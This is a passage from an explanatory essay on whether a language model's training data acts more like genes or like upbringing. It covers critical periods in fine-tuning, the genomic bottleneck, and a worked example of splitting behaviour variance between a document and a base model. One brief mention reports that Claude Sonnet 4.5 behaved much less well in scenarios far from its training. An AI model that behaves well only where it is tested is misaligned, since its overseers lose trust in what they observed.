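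Rahwan and colleagues point out that the code and data behind the most widely used AI systems are often proprietary, so outsiders can observe only inputs and outputs. An auditor outside the company is then worse off than a geneticist, who can at least read a participant's DNA.

### When genes and data act

A gene stays in an organism's cells and can act throughout life, so a geneticist can reduce its activity even in an adult animal. A document affects a model only at the steps that train on it, and afterwards only the resulting parameter changes remain. Researchers therefore can't switch off a document in a finished model. They can disable one of the model's attention heads to test the mechanism behind a behaviour, but this doesn't show which text produced that mechanism.

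Because data acts only briefly, its timing matters. Yang and Park pretrained some models on data that never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and these models formed two separate maps. Adding the missing comparisons during fine-tuning did not join the maps. None of the 25 fine-tuned models passed the researchers' threshold on mixed questions, while 62 of the 278 ordinary copies did. This looks like a critical period in animal development, after which an experience no longer has its usual effect. An investigator who tested the comparisons only by adding them at the end would have concluded that they were useless.

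### The genomic bottleneck

The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that it holds about $10^9$ bits, while a full wiring diagram of the cortex would need at least $10^{15}$. The genome must instead contain rules for wiring. To show that a small set of rules can specify a much larger working network, they trained a network with about 2,000 parameters to generate all 600,000 parameters of a second network, which reads handwritten digits. The second network got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained one.

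Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training would not give AIs human traits even if it copied the conditions in which humans evolved. In their account, natural selection strongly favoured simple solutions because everything it selected for had to fit into three billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes. Early humans did better if they seemed like good friends, and genes that made people into real friends were a simpler way to achieve this than genes for a complete guide to when deception is useful. Gradient descent calculates a separate change for each of billions of parameters at every step, and can store a huge number of conversational patterns without needing such a shortcut.

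If they are right, similar behaviour in two settings may rest on separate patterns with separate sources in the data. This would fit Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in scenarios close to its training and much less well in distant ones. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) makes the related point that an error which survives compression through a genome probably reflects something basic about the task rather than an arbitrary quirk of training. Language models do not go through this compression, so more of their quirks may be arbitrary.

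The argument is sound about the size of the two channels but less convincing as a comparison of people with models. Adult behaviour also depends on learning, which does not have to pass through the genome. Shuvaev and colleagues treat evolution as an outer loop and learning within a lifetime as an inner loop, and training on text resembles the inner loop at least as much as the outer one. Models have a bottleneck too. The smaller Olmo 3 model saw about 850 tokens of pretraining text per parameter, far too many to store separately. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions. They call their account of how language models store patterns a "wild guess" and advise using biological analogies with care.

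Setting every parameter directly does not make causes easier to trace, because every document in a batch can affect nearly all the parameters at once.

### Whether data resembles genes or upbringing

In most respects, training data is more like upbringing than genes. It works through learning, its effect depends on when it arrives, and only its traces last. *Machine behaviour* makes the best argument for the genetic comparison, which is that developers hand datasets down from one system to the next. Among the Gemini models, for example, one model's answers passed its habits to another. But people also pass on habits by teaching, so being handed down does not make something genetic.

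Whether training data counts as nature or nurture depends on where an investigation starts. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can treat the pretrained model as a fixed inheritance and its own data as the upbringing. For the company that did the pretraining, the pretraining data is part of the upbringing too. The same web page can therefore count as nature in one investigation and nurture in another, whereas a gene always counts as nature.

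### How much of a behaviour is due to a document

Geneticists learned from Lewontin's plant example that the share of variation attributed to a cause can change even when every cause works exactly as before. The same is true of training data. Suppose a company fine-tunes two base models, each with and without a certain document, and measures how often each resulting model shows a behaviour. The share of variation attributed to the document could change even if the document's effect on each base model stayed the same.

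| | Base model 1 | Base model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Document included | 60% | 10% |
| Document left out | 10% | 10% |

If the four combinations are equally common, the average rate is 22.5%. Including the document raises the average from 10% to 35%, and so does using base model 1. The variance between the four rates is 468.75 squared percentage points. The document, the base model and their interaction each account for 156.25 of this, so the document "explains" a third of the variation.

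With base model 1 alone, the document explains all of it. With base model 2 alone, the rate never varies and the document has no effect. More generally, if a fraction $q$ of the models use base model 1, and half of each kind train on the document, the document's share is

$$\frac{q}{2-q}$$

This is 5% when a tenth of the models use base model 1 and 82% when nine-tenths do, even though the document's effect on each base model is the same in both cases.

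In real experiments, too, the share of a behaviour attributed to each cause depends on which models are studied. In Itzhak and colleagues' study of cognitive biases, the choice of instruction set made a small visible difference to the overall bias patterns of the OLMo models but not to those of the T5 models. Any single figure for the importance of instruction data would therefore depend on how many models of each kind were in the study. Yang and Park calculated how much of the variation in their models' accuracy came from the pretraining seed and how much from the fine-tuning seed. The pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% among seven models picked to cover the whole range of performance and 73.6% among 43 models picked at random, and each figure is correct for the models it describes.

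Neither kind of figure can divide one particular model's behaviour between its causes. For example, the model that combines base model 1 with the document misbehaves 60% of the time. Removing the document would lower the rate by 50 points, and so would replacing the base model. Together the two effects add up to 100 points, but there are only 60 to explain.

"The data caused it" is still a meaningful claim if it refers to a comparison. It can mean that this model, trained in the same way without the document, would misbehave 10% of the time, or that the document accounts for much of the difference within a stated group of models. It cannot mean that the data is responsible instead of the base model. A team that controls only the fine-tuning data will naturally call the document the cause, while a team choosing between base models will blame the base model. Both are right, and either team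 could bring the rate down to 10% by changing what it controls.
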